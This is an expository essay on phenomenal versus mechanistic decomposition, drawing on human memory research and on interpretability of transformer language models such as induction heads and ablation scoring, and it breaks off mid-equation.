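# Phenomenal and mechanistic decomposition in explaining minds and neural networks

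## Two ways of taking a cognitive system apart

Phenomenal and mechanistic decomposition are two ways of dividing up a cognitive system to understand it. A phenomenal decomposition sorts what the system does into types, as psychologists do when they separate memory for facts from memory for events. A mechanistic decomposition divides the system itself into parts and works out what each part contributes. The philosopher of science William Bechtel drew the contrast under these names in two works of 2008, the paper *Mechanisms in Cognitive Psychology* and the book *Mental Mechanisms*, using research on human memory as his example. Researchers can likewise sort the things a trained neural network does or look inside it for the components responsible, and they can easily mistake one kind of result for the other.

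### Memory, divided twice

Psychologists commonly recognize at least four types of memory. Working memory holds a few items for some seconds, as when someone reads a phone number and then dials it. Procedural memory covers skills, like riding a bicycle, which people can keep without remembering how they learned them. Semantic memory covers facts and word meanings, which people usually retrieve without recalling when or where they learned them. Episodic memory covers particular experiences in a person's own life. The evidence for these divisions comes from laboratory tasks and from patients with brain damage who lose one type and keep another.

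A friend asks a woman what she ate at a wedding last summer, and after a moment she answers that it was trout. The list of types classifies this as episodic memory but doesn't explain what happened during that moment. Bechtel discusses a proposal that does, by the psychologists Randy Buckner and Daniel Schacter, who treat remembering as reconstruction. In their account, areas at the front of the brain direct attention toward regions further back that take part in the initial processing of information, and the brain uses those regions again. Meanwhile, regions in the left parietal cortex seem to track the perception or decision that the information is old, whether or not it is the right answer.

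Parts of this sketch may be wrong, but its items differ in kind from those on the first list. Directing attention and registering that something is old are things that would have to happen for the woman to remember the trout, not types of memory. The first list could keep growing, with memory for faces or memory for melodies, without ever including them.

### Phenomena and mechanisms

A phenomenon, here, is something a whole system does regularly enough to call for explanation. Regularity matters because single episodes vary. Herschbach and Bechtel (2014) note in *Mental Mechanisms and Psychological Construction* that the same frightening stimulus can produce different behavior and bodily responses in the same person on different days. Researchers try to explain the pattern across occasions rather than find a separate mechanism for each one.

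Psychologists often call such patterns "effects". The spacing effect, which Hermann Ebbinghaus described in 1885, is that people recall more when they spread their learning out than when they do it all at once. As Bechtel notes, this describes a finding but does not explain it. Phenomena are also not always obvious. Until William Harvey's work in the seventeenth century, physicians thought that two kinds of blood flowed outward from the heart to the tissues, so they did not know there was any circulation to explain.

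In much of biology and psychology, mechanisms explain phenomena. In *Explanation*, Bechtel and Abrahamsen (2005) define a mechanism as "a structure performing a function" by virtue of its parts, the operations they perform and the way these are organized. The coordinated functioning of the whole gives rise to one or more phenomena. The word "function" need not imply a purpose, and *Clarifying the relation between mechanistic explanations and reductionism* uses it for the behavior of the mechanism as a whole. In 2010 Bechtel and Abrahamsen added, in a clause that Zednik (2011) quotes, that the functioning shows itself in changes over time in the properties of the parts and operations.

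Bechtel and Abrahamsen use the heart as an illustration. A part is a structural component, such as a chamber or a valve. An operation is what a part does to contribute to the phenomenon. Chambers contract and relax, and valves stop blood from flowing backward. Parts can also be passive in an operation, as blood is when a chamber pushes it. Organization is the arrangement of parts and operations in space and time. Blood has to pass from atrium to valve to ventricle, and the contractions must come in the right order, or the same parts performing the same operations will not pump. Organization distinguishes a mechanism from a heap, whose properties are simple sums of its members' properties.

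Localization is the further step of assigning an operation to the part that performs it. Cells harvest energy from food in three stages, and by the middle of the twentieth century cell biologists had placed each in its own part of the cell: glycolysis in the cytoplasm, the citric acid cycle in the inner space of the mitochondrion, and the last stage in the folds of its inner membrane. Researchers can know a good deal about both the operations and the parts before they can match them.

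People explain a phenomenon by giving a model of its mechanism in words, diagrams or equations. The explanation is this model rather than the mechanism itself, and Bechtel and Abrahamsen point out that the model can be wrong and still be a mechanistic explanation in form. Every mechanism is also a mechanism of some phenomenon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) calls this a truism with consequences, because relevance to the phenomenon determines what is part of the mechanism. A researcher cannot decide which components count until she has said what she wants explained, so some phenomenal decomposition, even a rough one, has to come first.

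### Bechtel's complaint

Bechtel introduces phenomenal decomposition partly as a criticism. In the third section of his paper, he contrasts it with mechanistic decomposition and uses the history of memory research to show which kind psychologists had been doing. They separated short-term from long-term memory, then added a very brief sensory store. Within long-term memory, they separated what people can state from what they can only do, and they divided what people can state into memory for episodes and memory for facts. Bechtel concludes that memory researchers had mostly sorted phenomena into types, whereas an explanation needs the set of operations behind a single phenomenon.

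The complaint also applies to critics of memory types. Henry Roediger and colleagues rejected the idea of largely independent memory systems and argued that different tasks draw on a common pool of operations. Although this resembles the mechanistic program, Bechtel observes that neither they nor other advocates of processing accounts specify these operations. He attributes the omission to limited evidence rather than carelessness. For most of the field's history, psychologists had only behavior to go on, which gives little guidance about the steps that transform information in the head.

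Chapter 2 of Bechtel's book opens with a section on the "Phenomenal Decomposition of Memory into Types of Memory", followed by one on the mechanistic decomposition of memory into component processes or operations. The last section is on whether the phenomenon of memory itself needs reconstituting. In this order, the two decompositions look like stages of one inquiry, in which researchers can return to the first stage because of what they find in the second.

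Reliance on phenomenal decompositions extends beyond memory research, and Herschbach and Bechtel call it extremely common in psychology. Their examples include the old faculty psychology, Franz Joseph Gall's phrenology, which assigned mental faculties to regions of the brain, and the ordinary division of the mind into memory, perception and language. Theories that treat fear, anger and sadness as basic emotions, each with its own place in the brain, also rely on phenomenal decomposition. When brain imaging arrived, researchers often used categories like these to choose which activities to localize.

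Sorting cannot be a mistake in itself if every mechanism needs a phenomenon. The complaint is fair when researchers stop at the sorting or present the sorted list as an explanation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists taxonomies among things that are not mechanisms and gives the periodic table as its example. The table contains information about how innumerable mechanisms work but describes none of them. It is still valuable, even though it does not explain how a chemical reaction happens.

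### Telling a type from an operation

One can tell a type from an operation by asking what performs it. It is a type if the whole system performs it and how the system does so still needs explaining. If a part performs it as a contribution to what the whole does, it is an operation, and it will usually differ in kind from what the whole does.

The second half of the test relies on a claim that Herschbach and Bechtel treat as central to mechanistic explanation: a mechanism's parts perform different operations from the mechanism as a whole. A heart valve, for example, does not circulate blood. If each component of memory itself remembered things, describing the components would leave remembering as puzzling as before. By this test, "episodic memory" is a type, because the woman as a whole remembers the wedding and we still have to explain how. "Directing attention toward posterior regions"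 counts as an operation, at least if frontal areas do it.

Diagrams can make the test harder to apply. In 1968 Richard Atkinson and Richard Shiffrin published a mathematical model in which control processes transfer information from a sensory register to short-term memory and then to long-term memory. Short-term and long-term memory are types of memory, and drawing them as boxes joined by arrows does not make them operations, because how anything inside a box is remembered is still unexplained. The transfer between boxes is a better candidate for an operation, since a part of the system might perform it and it is not itself an act of remembering.

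Vocabulary also causes problems. Some psychologists hold that the mind constructs emotions out of more basic ingredients, and they have proposed categorizing as one of them. Herschbach and Bechtel are sympathetic to the project but wary of treating categorizing as an ingredient. They point out that whole agents categorize, even bacteria, and that different agents may do so through different operations. Categorizing therefore counts as an operation only once someone has identified a part that does it and can describe what that part does in other terms.

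The test gives a fixed answer only once someone has named the system and the phenomenon to be explained. Pumping blood is a phenomenon when the system is the heart, but an operation when the system is the circulatory system, because it is what the heart contributes to circulation. The answer can change in this way because mechanisms nest. Bechtel and Abrahamsen describe mechanistic explanation as recursive: many components are themselves mechanisms, which researchers can explain in turn. In many disputes about whether something is "really" an operation, nobody has named the system and the phenomenon.

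If a part seems to do the same thing as the whole system, that is a reason to suspect an error but doesn't prove one, because a single component sometimes does produce the whole phenomenon. Herschbach and Bechtel allow that such a finding can be correct, but add that it only moves the mechanism into the component and leaves open how the component produces the phenomenon.

### Three confusions about the words

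In "phenomenal decomposition", the word "phenomenal" comes from "phenomenon" in the scientist's sense, and a thermostat or a language model has phenomena in this sense whether or not it has experiences. Philosophers of mind use "phenomenal" for what an experience is like to the one who has it, as in "phenomenal consciousness". The two senses are easier to confuse in memory research, because the psychologist Endel Tulving came to tie episodic memory to a conscious sense of reliving the past. His claim is about one type of memory and has no bearing on what makes a decomposition phenomenal.

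A phenomenal decomposition also differs from what the philosophers David Kaplan and Carl Craver call a phenomenal model. The decomposition divides many performances into several phenomena, while the model describes one phenomenon from outside. A researcher might divide memory into four types and then write a phenomenal model of each. *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations* (Siegel and Craver, 2023) reports that a phenomenal model describes a mechanism's inputs, its outputs and the things that modulate it, without describing its relevant internal causal structure. The ideal gas law can serve as one. Someone who asks why gases expand when heated and is given the equation pV = nRT has only received a more exact statement of what she asked about. The same law can help explain why a particular balloon popped after a child warmed it with a hair dryer, because that question is about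 a prior cause rather than inner workings.

Neither of the two explains how the system works inside. Siegel and Craver give an example of a hollow explanation, that the hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, encodes memories because it has the function of encoding memories. But both help to specify what an explanation has to explain, and a researcher who has described the phenomenon precisely can rule out many mechanisms before looking for one.

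In this literature, "functional decomposition" is a kind of mechanistic decomposition, although it sounds like a sorting of a system's functions and so like another name for the phenomenal kind. Bechtel and Abrahamsen distinguish two ways of decomposing a mechanism. Functional decomposition starts from the overall behavior and asks which lower-level operations contribute to it, as biochemists did when they resolved the breakdown of glucose into a series of reactions. Structural decomposition looks for the component parts. Electron microscopists, for example, described the folded inner membrane of the mitochondrion several years before anyone recognized its function. Different researchers in different fields generally propose the initial functional and structural decompositions, and fitting the two together can take a long period of mutual correction. Both are attempts to take one mechanism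 apart, whereas sorting memory into episodic and semantic implies that there may be more than one thing to explain.

### The components of a transformer

Applying the distinction to neural networks requires some vocabulary. Most current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network that takes in text and predicts what comes next. The text is split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the network holds a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers, each of which adds something to them.

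A layer contains attention heads, which move information between tokens, and neurons, which work on one position at a time. To update the vector at a given position, a head scores that position and each earlier one, turns the scores into proportions that sum to one, and adds a blend of information from those positions, weighted by the proportions. A head "attends" to a position when that position gets a large proportion. A neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers in the vector at one position, applies a simple nonlinear function to the result, and adds its contribution back to the vector.

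Weights are the numbers that training sets and that stay fixed when the network is in use. Activations are the numbers the network computes from a particular input, so they change with every text, and researchers usually treat the activations at one place in the network as a single vector. After the last layer the network computes one score for each token in its vocabulary, and these scores are the logits. If token *i* has logit *z*ᵢ, its probability of coming next is

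*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ),

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Raising every logit by the same amount changes nothing, which is why researchers often measure a behavior by the difference between two logits.

Researchers also intervene on a network's components. In ablation, they remove or neutralize a component, and in activation patching, they replace a component's activation on one input with its activation on another. In both cases, they see what changes in the output. A circuit is a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers propose as the mechanism of one behavior.

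### The test on a network

If a prompt contains an invented name, "Mirel Dovash", and some sentences later the word "Mirel" again, a capable language model will give a high logit to "Dovash" (treating each name as one token for simplicity). The model does this regularly for names that never occurred in its training data, so its completion of repeated names from the prompt is a phenomenon.

The same model will also continue "Marie" with "Curie" in a suitable sentence when "Curie" occurs nowhere in the prompt. A researcher might distinguish recall from the prompt from recall of facts learned in training, and then separate exact repetitions from repetitions in another spelling or language. This is good phenomenal decomposition, but each item is still something the whole network does, and it still makes sense to ask how the network does it. The items are types of behavior, even if the researcher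 gives them names like "the in-context memory system".

Two attention heads could complete the name in the prompt. At every position, a head in an early layer attends to the previous position and adds a record of that position's token to the current vector. The vector at "Dovash" therefore records that "Mirel" came before it. At the second "Mirel", a head in a later layer attends to positions whose record matches the current token. It attends to "Dovash" and copies that token's identity to the current position, which raises the logit for "Dovash". Interpretability researchers, who study the inner workings of trained networks, have found heads of this kind in real transformers and call the later one an induction head.

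The early head records a neighbor, and the later head matches and copies. Both activities count as operations because each is performed by a part and differs from what the whole network does, which is to complete names. The organization of the heads also matters, because if their order were reversed, the matching head would have no records to match against. If the researcher had labeled the second head "the name-completion head", she would have named a part after the phenomenon and left the mechanism undescribed.

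Ablation alone would not have prevented that. If she removes the early head and the network can no longer continue "Mirel" but still continues "Marie", she has some reason to distinguish the two types of recall, and she knows that the head matters to one of them. But to learn that the head records neighbors, she has to examine which positions it attends to and what it writes.

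## Sorting memory into types

Psychologists identified types of memory by comparing people's performance on different tasks. They took a task such as repeating a list of words and varied the number of items, the delay before the test or the kind of material. Above all, they looked for dissociations, in which performance on one task changes or fails while performance on another does not. They also checked the proposed types against patients, because brain damage can take away one ability and leave a closely related one intact, though some important patients were discovered before anyone had proposed the types their cases supported.

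### Load, delay and material

Miller (1956), in *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two*, reviewed studies of how much people can hold in mind at once. In one of them, summarized in Futility Closet's *Memory Limit* (2019), a psychologist read out random items, one per second, and asked people to repeat them. They managed about seven, whether the items were words, letters or numbers. People can remember more items by grouping them into what Miller called chunks. For example, someone who hears the digits 1-9-4-5-1-9-6-9 as the years 1945 and 1969 has two things to remember rather than eight.

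People can tell apart only a similar number of alternatives in a single judgment. Miller suspected that the match was a coincidence. He was already sorting capacities by doing so, since two limits can share a number without belonging to the same capacity.

The span of seven also turned out to vary with the material. Baddeley, Thomson and Buchanan (1975), in *Word Length and the Structure of Short-Term Memory*, found that people recall fewer long words than short ones. Even among words with the same number of syllables and speech sounds, those that take less time to say were easier to recall. People could recall about as many words as they could read in two seconds, so the limit may depend more on time than on the number of items.

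Peterson and Peterson (1959), in *Short-Term Retention of Individual Verbal Items*, varied the delay between hearing three consonants and recalling them. An experimenter spelled out the consonants, such as CHJ, and then spoke a three-digit number. The student counted backward from that number by threes or fours, in time with a metronome, until a red light came on, and then tried to recall the letters. The counting left little chance for silent rehearsal. In the first experiment, 24 students each did this 48 times, with delays of 3 to 18 seconds. They recalled less as the delay increased.

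In a second experiment, one group of students repeated the letters aloud on some trials before they began counting. Without repetition, they recalled 60 percent of the items after 3 seconds, 25 percent after 9 and 14 percent after 18. Three seconds of repetition raised these figures to 80, 48 and 34 percent.

Bechtel lists this study among the findings behind the distinction between short-term and long-term memory, though Peterson and Peterson did not propose a separate short-term store. They described what the students retained as the result of a trial of learning and fitted their forgetting curve with an equation from a statistical theory of learning. Rapid forgetting suggests a separate type of memory only by contrast, here with how much longer people retain material they have rehearsed enough.

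### Two patients

In 1953 the surgeon William Scoville treated H.M.'s severe epilepsy by removing his hippocampus and the tissue around it. The operation relieved the epilepsy but left H.M. with severe amnesia for anything he encountered afterward, and he also lost some earlier memories. Suzanne Corkin reported in 1968 that he could still learn new skills, although he never remembered learning them. Bechtel describes this as the first evidence of a dissociation between declarative memory, which covers what people can state, and procedural memory.

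H.M.'s case did not support dividing declarative memory further, because he had trouble with both events and facts. Tulving proposed separating memory for events from memory for facts in 1972, on behavioral evidence alone, and K.C. later gave him a striking example. As Tulving recounts in *Study of memory*, K.C. suffered brain damage in a motorcycle accident in 1980 (Bechtel gives the year as 1981). Afterward he could not recall any event from any period of his life, even with precise prompts. He still knew mathematics and history, could play chess and the organ, and could find his family's summer cottage on a map of Ontario. He could also learn new facts, but slowly and with much effort.

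Other patients show nearly the reverse pattern. UC San Diego's *Psychology and Neuroscience of Memory*, a set of teaching slides, compares K.C. with people who have semantic dementia, who lose general knowledge but have little trouble with episodic memory. Its example is a patient of the neurologist Ennio De Renzi who had lost knowledge of historical events, the meanings of common words and the basic attributes of living and nonliving things.

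### Recognizing a word and completing it

Tulving had long assumed that memory was one thing. In explaining why he changed his mind, he first names an experiment from the summer of 1980. Tulving, Schacter and Stark (1982), in *Priming Effects in Word-Fragment Completion Are Independent of Recognition Memory*, showed 24 people a list of 96 words, each for five seconds. An hour later, the participants took two tests on half of these words, mixed with an equal number of new ones. In the recognition test, they saw whole words and said whether each had been on the list. In the fragment test, they filled in missing letters, as in A--A--IN for "assassin". They returned after seven days and took both tests on the other half, again mixed with new words.

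Recognition got much worse over the week. Participants called 78 percent of the studied words old after an hour but only 58 percent after seven days, while the share of new words they wrongly called old rose from 23 to 33 percent. Performance on the fragments hardly changed. When the fragment test came first, participants completed 47 percent of the studied words after an hour and 46 percent after a week, compared with about 31 percent of the new words at both times. Psychologists call this advantage for previously encountered items priming.

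Tulving and colleagues also asked whether the words that people recognized were the same ones they could complete. Two outcomes are stochastically independent if knowing one does not change the probability of the other. If R stands for recognizing a word and F for completing its fragment, independence means that

P(R and F) = P(R) × P(F).

The proportions below are for studied words after one hour, when the recognition test came first.

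| | Completed the fragment | Did not complete it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called the word old | .512 | .271 | .783 |
| Called the word new | .136 | .081 | .217 |
| Total | .648 | .352 | 1.000 |

If recognition and completion were independent, the top left cell would be .783 × .648, or .507. The observed value was .512. Equivalently, participants completed 65 percent of the words they had just recognized (.512 / .783) and 63 percent of the words they had failed to recognize (.136 / .217). After a week, the observed proportion was .385, and independence predicts .375. The result was the same for new words at both delays.

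The independence held only when recognition came first. In the other order, participants succeeded on both tests for .417 of the studied words after an hour, whereas independence predicts .374. Tulving and colleagues attributed this to the fragment test, because completing a word gives a person another chance to study it. That is plausible, but the recognition test also exposes people to every word, and this raised the completion of new words from about 31 to 54 percent. Every word in the table had received this extra exposure, so a good part of the priming did not come from the study list. This could have made it harder to detect a link between recognizing a word and being primed by the list.

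Bechtel uses the experiment to illustrate the distinction between episodic and semantic memory, but Tulving and colleagues interpreted it differently. They agreed that filling in fragments is a semantic task, because it relies on knowledge of words, but they doubted that priming was a change in semantic memory. Priming did not fade over a week, although a temporary activation of stored knowledge should have, and other studies had found that it shrank or disappeared when people heard a word at study and saw it at test. They were tempted to attribute priming to another memory system that nobody yet understood well.

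### What a dissociation supports

A single dissociation, in which one ability is impaired and another is not, does not show that the two depend on different systems. K.C. could not recollect events but could still state facts, and this could happen even if both abilities depended on a single resource. Suppose that recollecting an event takes 80 units of that resource and stating a fact takes 40. Brain damage that leaves a person with 60 units will then abolish recollection and spare factual knowledge, even though nothing in the brain is dedicated to either.

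A double dissociation rules out a single shared resource as the explanation. If De Renzi's patient could recollect events but had lost common facts, that resource would have to contain at least 80 units and fewer than 40 at the same time, which is impossible. Two patients with opposite deficits are therefore much stronger evidence than either alone that the two performances do not depend on all the same things in the same way.

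Even a double dissociation doesn't establish two memory systems, because a single store could produce the same pattern. In such a store, each record of a word might include both its appearance and its meaning. A fragment test would rely mostly on appearance, and a test with the cue "the word that meant a hired killer" would rely mostly on meaning. Changing the typeface between study and test might then impair performance on the fragment test but not on the meaning test. Having people count letters at study rather than think about meaning might do the opposite. Damage could also dissociate the two tests if it reached only the part of each record that one of them needs.

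Tulving sets out this rival account before rejecting it. In his example, someone in an experiment reads the sentence "AARDVARKS EAT ANTS" and can later recollect seeing it, answer a question about what aardvarks eat and complete a fragment of one of its words. A believer in unitary memory holds that a single representation of the event supports all three, and that different cues and instructions give access to different features of it. Tulving holds instead that different systems store the look of the letters, the fact about aardvarks and the experience of reading the sentence. Both accounts predict that someone can succeed at one of these tasks and fail at another, so the dissociation alone does not show which account is right.

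Some experiments show that the demands of a test affect whether repeated study helps. *Perceptual and Conceptual Processes in Implicit and Explicit Tests* reports that repeating items at study helped people recognize words later but did not help them complete word fragments or identify fragments of pictures. Repetition did help when people used the same kinds of fragments as cues to deliberately recall the studied items. The simpler explanation is that deliberate recall draws more on meaning, whichever cue a person receives, though a defender of separate systems can say that the new instructions brought in another system.

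Blaxton's 1989 results, which UC San Diego's slides list among the objections to memory systems, are a bigger problem for defenders of those systems. Blaxton found dissociations between tasks that supposedly use the same system. Cued recall with cues related in meaning dissociated from cued recall with cues similar in spelling, although both should use episodic memory. Completing word fragments also dissociated from answering general-knowledge questions, although both should use semantic memory. If every dissociation required a new system, episodic and semantic memory would each have to be split again, with no obvious place to stop.

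Stochastic independence also needs careful interpretation, because combining data can hide a link between two tests. In an invented example, half the words are rare, and people recognize 80 percent of them and complete 40 percent. The other half are common, and the figures are reversed. Within each half, people succeed on both tests for 36 percent of the words, more than the 32 percent that independence predicts, so the two performances are linked. When the halves are combined, people recognize 60 percent of the words, complete 60 percent and do both for 36 percent, which is exactly what independence predicts (.6 × .6). Tulving and colleagues combined the responses of all participants to all words, so their table cannot rule out a hidden link of this kind. Even real independence would not prove that there are two stores, because two features of a single record can also be retrieved independently.

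Memory is hard to sort into types partly because psychologists observe performance on tasks, not the memory systems themselves. In *Autonoesis and the Galilean science of memory*, Andonovski argues that theorists posited these systems as underlying competences that interact nearly all the time. A task can draw on several systems, and a system can contribute to several tasks. On this view, the episodic system is neither necessary nor sufficient for success on a task that psychologists call episodic. For example, a person might pass a recognition test because a word feels familiar, without recollecting anything. Andonovski says such theories need "crucial data", which one theory predicts and its rivals do not.

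By this standard, the case for separating episodic from semantic memory is better than the case for a separate system behind word-fragment priming. It includes behavioral differences and patients who have lost either kind of memory while keeping the other, and a rival explanation has to account for why all this evidence separates the two in roughly the same way. The standard view is still that memory consists of several systems, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as having distinct kinds of representation, principles of operation and neural substrates. Later imaging studies complicated this view by finding the same brain areas active across supposedly separate systems. The dissociations are still fairly secure as evidence about phenomena. They show that people can lose or keep these abilities separately, which is reason enough not to assume that one explanation will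 cover both.

### Types drawn as boxes

Psychologists often went further and gave each type its own component. Atkinson and Shiffrin (1968), in *Human Memory*, list the sensory register and the short-term store under the heading "Structural Features of the Memory System". The Psychonomic Society's post *Reading Atkinson and Shiffrin (1968) Is Good For You* explains that the stores are permanent features of the system, while the use of control processes varies. The distinction between remembering for seconds and remembering for years had become a distinction between places that information passes through.

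Arranging the types of memory as boxes in a pathway gave them an order, which a list lacks, and that order can be tested in patients. If information has to go through the short-term store to reach the long-term one, damage to the short-term store should interfere with forming long-term memories. In 1970 Tim Shallice and Elizabeth Warrington described patients whose short-term memory was impaired but whose long-term memory for the same materials was intact, which is hard to explain if there is only one route to long-term memory.

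In 1985 Tulving arranged the long-term systems in a hierarchy. As Bechtel describes it, the semantic system relies on processing in the procedural system, and the episodic system relies on the semantic one. K.C.'s case fits this hierarchy well, because damage to the episodic system should leave the systems below it working. Semantic dementia fits less well, because if remembering events relies on the semantic system, someone who no longer knows what common words mean should also have serious trouble remembering events. A defender of the hierarchy could reply that enough of the semantic system survives in these patients, but would then need to specify how much is enough.

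### How sorting prepares for explanation

When researchers sort memory into types, they describe what needs explaining, and they can get that description wrong. UC San Diego's slides include the example of Franco Magnani, who painted his childhood hometown of Pontito, Italy, from vivid dreams about it. His painting of the view from his bedroom window looks like a record of what he used to see, but it shows more than anyone could see from a single point. The psychologist Frederic Bartlett found similar changes when he asked people to retell a Native American story, "The War of the Ghosts", after various delays. They left out ghosts, supplied reasons for puzzling events and replaced unfamiliar details with familiar ones. A researcher who assumed that people remember by replaying stored records would look for the mechanism behind something people do not do.

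Dividing memory into types helps researchers avoid the related mistake of seeking one explanation for different phenomena. It also affects which parts are relevant to each explanation. H.M. learned skills without most of his hippocampus, so a model of skill learning can probably leave out the hippocampus, but a model of how people form new memories of events probably has to include it.

Researchers also need the types to design experiments, because most experiments compare two conditions. In 1987 Tulving worked with David Ingvar and Jarl Risberg in Lund, Sweden, on an early study of blood flow in the brain. During some scans, people silently reminisced about events in their own lives, and during others they thought about facts. Without the distinction between episodic and semantic memory, there would have been no reason to compare these two activities. Such a comparison is limited, since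 a difference in blood flow shows only that the conditions differed in some way. According to the UC San Diego slides, researchers who always compare the same two types may also overlook operations that both types share.

### The Donkey Kong transistor

The danger of choosing phenomena poorly is easiest to see in a system people already understand. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied methods from neuroscience to a simulation of the MOS 6502, a processor used in early home computers and the Atari game console. They treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as three behaviors of the chip. Then they disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time, forcing each one's input high so that it stayed permanently on, and ran each game. They counted a game as lost if the system failed to draw its first frame.

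| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| No game failed | 1,565 |
| One game failed | 186 |
| Two games failed | 200 |
| All three games failed | 1,560 |

These published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the number of transistors, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the argument. Disabling one of the 186 transistors in the second row might stop Donkey Kong and leave Space Invaders running, while disabling another might do the reverse. The same pattern in a pair of patients would be a double dissociation, and a neuroscientist might well conclude that the chip has a Donkey Kong system and a Space Invaders system.

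The chip's transistors make up simple circuits, such as those that add numbers, which any program can use, so none is dedicated to a particular game. A transistor matters to only one of the three games when that game happens to need the circuit in a way that the others do not. Jonas and Kording therefore expect that the classes would not carry over to other games. If they had tested ten games rather than three, many of the "Donkey Kong transistors" would probably have mattered to several.

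The label also overstates what they measured. The simulator was too slow for anyone to play a game for a reasonable length of time, so the behavior they measured was only starting up and drawing one picture. Describing the result as a loss of the ability to play Donkey Kong therefore misdescribes the phenomenon.

The lesions are still informative, since each one correctly shows that a certain transistor made a difference on this chip with this game. The trouble comes from sorting the chip's behavior by game. That division matters to players, but each game uses many operations and shares most of them with other games, so a failure to start Donkey Kong reveals much less about a transistor than a failure to add two numbers would. Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have meant more if the processor had performed the same mathematical operation at every step, or if they had controlled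 exactly which code it was running.

The many differences between a brain and a processor, which Jonas and Kording acknowledge, do not make lesions easier to interpret in a brain. One difference is that a brain can reorganize after damage, which their chip could not. Psychologists also can't write a program that makes a person repeat a single operation, and a task like recalling a list may be closer to running a video game than to performing a single addition.

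### Does research start from phenomena?

Feest (2017), in *Phenomena and Objects of Research in the Cognitive and Behavioral Sciences*, argues that philosophers who write about mechanisms have taken for granted that researchers settle on a phenomenon first and then look for its mechanism, and that this picture fits psychology badly. She argues that most experiments are meant to describe, rather than explain, an "object of research", such as working memory, whose boundaries nobody knows yet. She calls such objects "epistemically blurry".

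Her main example is the capacity of working memory. Miller's estimate was seven items, give or take two, and in 2000 Nelson Cowan argued for four, give or take one. The estimates differ partly because people group items into chunks. To count what someone is holding in mind, a psychologist has to know which items the person has grouped. Cowan's critics disagreed with his definition of a chunk and asked how he could be sure that he had prevented further grouping. Feest points out that they were disputing how to describe working memory, rather than proposing explanations of a phenomenon everyone already agreed on.

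She also finds the word "phenomenon" ambiguous. Some philosophers use it both for narrow regularities, such as the effect of chunking on recall, and for broad capacities, such as spatial memory. In her view, the narrow regularities mostly serve as evidence about the broad capacities. Researchers who study how mice find their way through a maze usually want to know what spatial memory is like, for instance whether it resembles a map and from what perspective, rather than to explain the maze performance for its own sake.

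The usual reply is that mechanists already allow for revision. Bechtel and Robert Richardson argued in 1993 that researchers often "reconstitute" a phenomenon, or redescribe it in light of what they learn about the mechanism. Feest doesn't think this argument goes far enough, because it still treats explanation as the main goal of research and description as a step toward it.

A better reply is that psychologists can't answer her descriptive questions without some idea of how the system works. Cowan could not estimate capacity without assumptions about how people form chunks. The Petersons made their students count backward because they believed that people keep letters in mind by rehearsing them. Without that belief, they would have measured something else. In both cases, the description of the phenomenon relied on a rough and possibly mistaken idea of the mechanism. Description and explanation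 are therefore harder to separate than Feest's contrast suggests, and she agrees that a concept like memory is ultimately meant to explain behavior.

The reply works only if mechanists stop treating the phenomenon as something researchers settle before they study its mechanism. Mechanists would also benefit from adopting her distinction between an experimental effect and the capacity it is evidence for. The Petersons' forgetting curve is a regularity, but very few psychologists would be interested in a mechanism that explained only why students forget the letters CHJ while counting backward.

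## Sorting what a network does before looking inside it

An interpretability researcher chooses what to explain by writing a set of prompts and a rule for scoring the network's answers. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) lists this as the first of five steps in finding a circuit. The researcher then decides which components and connections to consider, finds the ones that matter, works out what each one does, and tests whether the circuit on its own reproduces the behavior. She relies on the prompts and the score throughout. A component matters if ablating it changes the score by more than a set threshold, and a circuit is faithful if it scores nearly as well as the full network.

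Her results are about one number, measured on the prompts she wrote, even if she describes her topic as the recall of names from a prompt. The Petersons' results were similarly limited to their tests with three consonants.

### What the prompts and the score settle

Suppose every prompt introduces two invented people, Mirel Dovash and Tavin Orsk, and ends with a second "Mirel". The researcher scores the network by the logit of "Dovash" minus the logit of another word of her choice. She then ablates an attention head and compares three logits.

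| | "Dovash" | "Orsk" | "table" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full network | 12 | 9 | 2 |
| Head ablated | 8 | 5 | 2 |

If she compares "Dovash" with "table", the score falls from 10 to 6 and the head looks important. If she compares it with "Orsk", the score stays at 3 and she leaves the head out of the circuit. Both results are correct, because the head raises the logits of surnames from the prompt in general. This helps the network produce one of those surnames but doesn't help it pick the right one. Those are different phenomena, and her choice of comparison word determined which one she studied, perhaps without her noticing.

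The prompts matter as much. If each prompt contained only one surname, a network that copied any surname in the prompt would score as well as one that matched first names to surnames. Testing the circuit for faithfulness would not reveal the problem, because researchers normally run that test on the same kind of prompt. A dataset can also mix behaviors that depend on different mechanisms, and sometimes researchers can discover this only by looking inside the network.

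Rai and colleagues advise choosing a behavior that the model performs with high accuracy, since poor performance suggests that the mechanism is missing or ill-defined. This advice is sensible for finding components, but it steers researchers toward what networks do well, and a network's errors are often better evidence of how it works.

### Performance and behavior

Many AI datasets are benchmarks, fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. Holtzman, West and Zettlemoyer (2023) argue in *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* that benchmarks measure how well models perform tasks, but researchers have hardly begun to sort the behaviors that make this performance possible. They point out that nobody could work out a bicycle's gears from data on its performance.

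Their main example is copying. A model that summarizes a news article has to copy names that it never encountered in training. Someone who looked only at its score for summaries would probably not notice whether it was copying. A score can also suggest an ability that a system doesn't need. In one benchmark, systems judge how a second sentence relates to a first, and researchers found that a system could do well without reading the first.

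Holtzman and colleagues imagine a new model, the "Newformer", which has no attention heads and outperforms every transformer, but which nobody can afford to train again. Techniques for reading attention patterns would be useless on it, just as techniques for interpreting the gates in recurrent networks, an earlier design, could not be used on transformers. Researchers could still ask whether the Newformer copies, whether it repeats itself more than its training text does, and how many examples it needs to pick up a task.

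By a behavior, they mean a rule that takes an input and predicts some aspect of the output, such as whether the model will get stuck repeating itself. They measure how much a rule *B* reveals about a model *M* by the mutual information

I(*M*; *B*) = H(*M*) − H(*M* | *B*),

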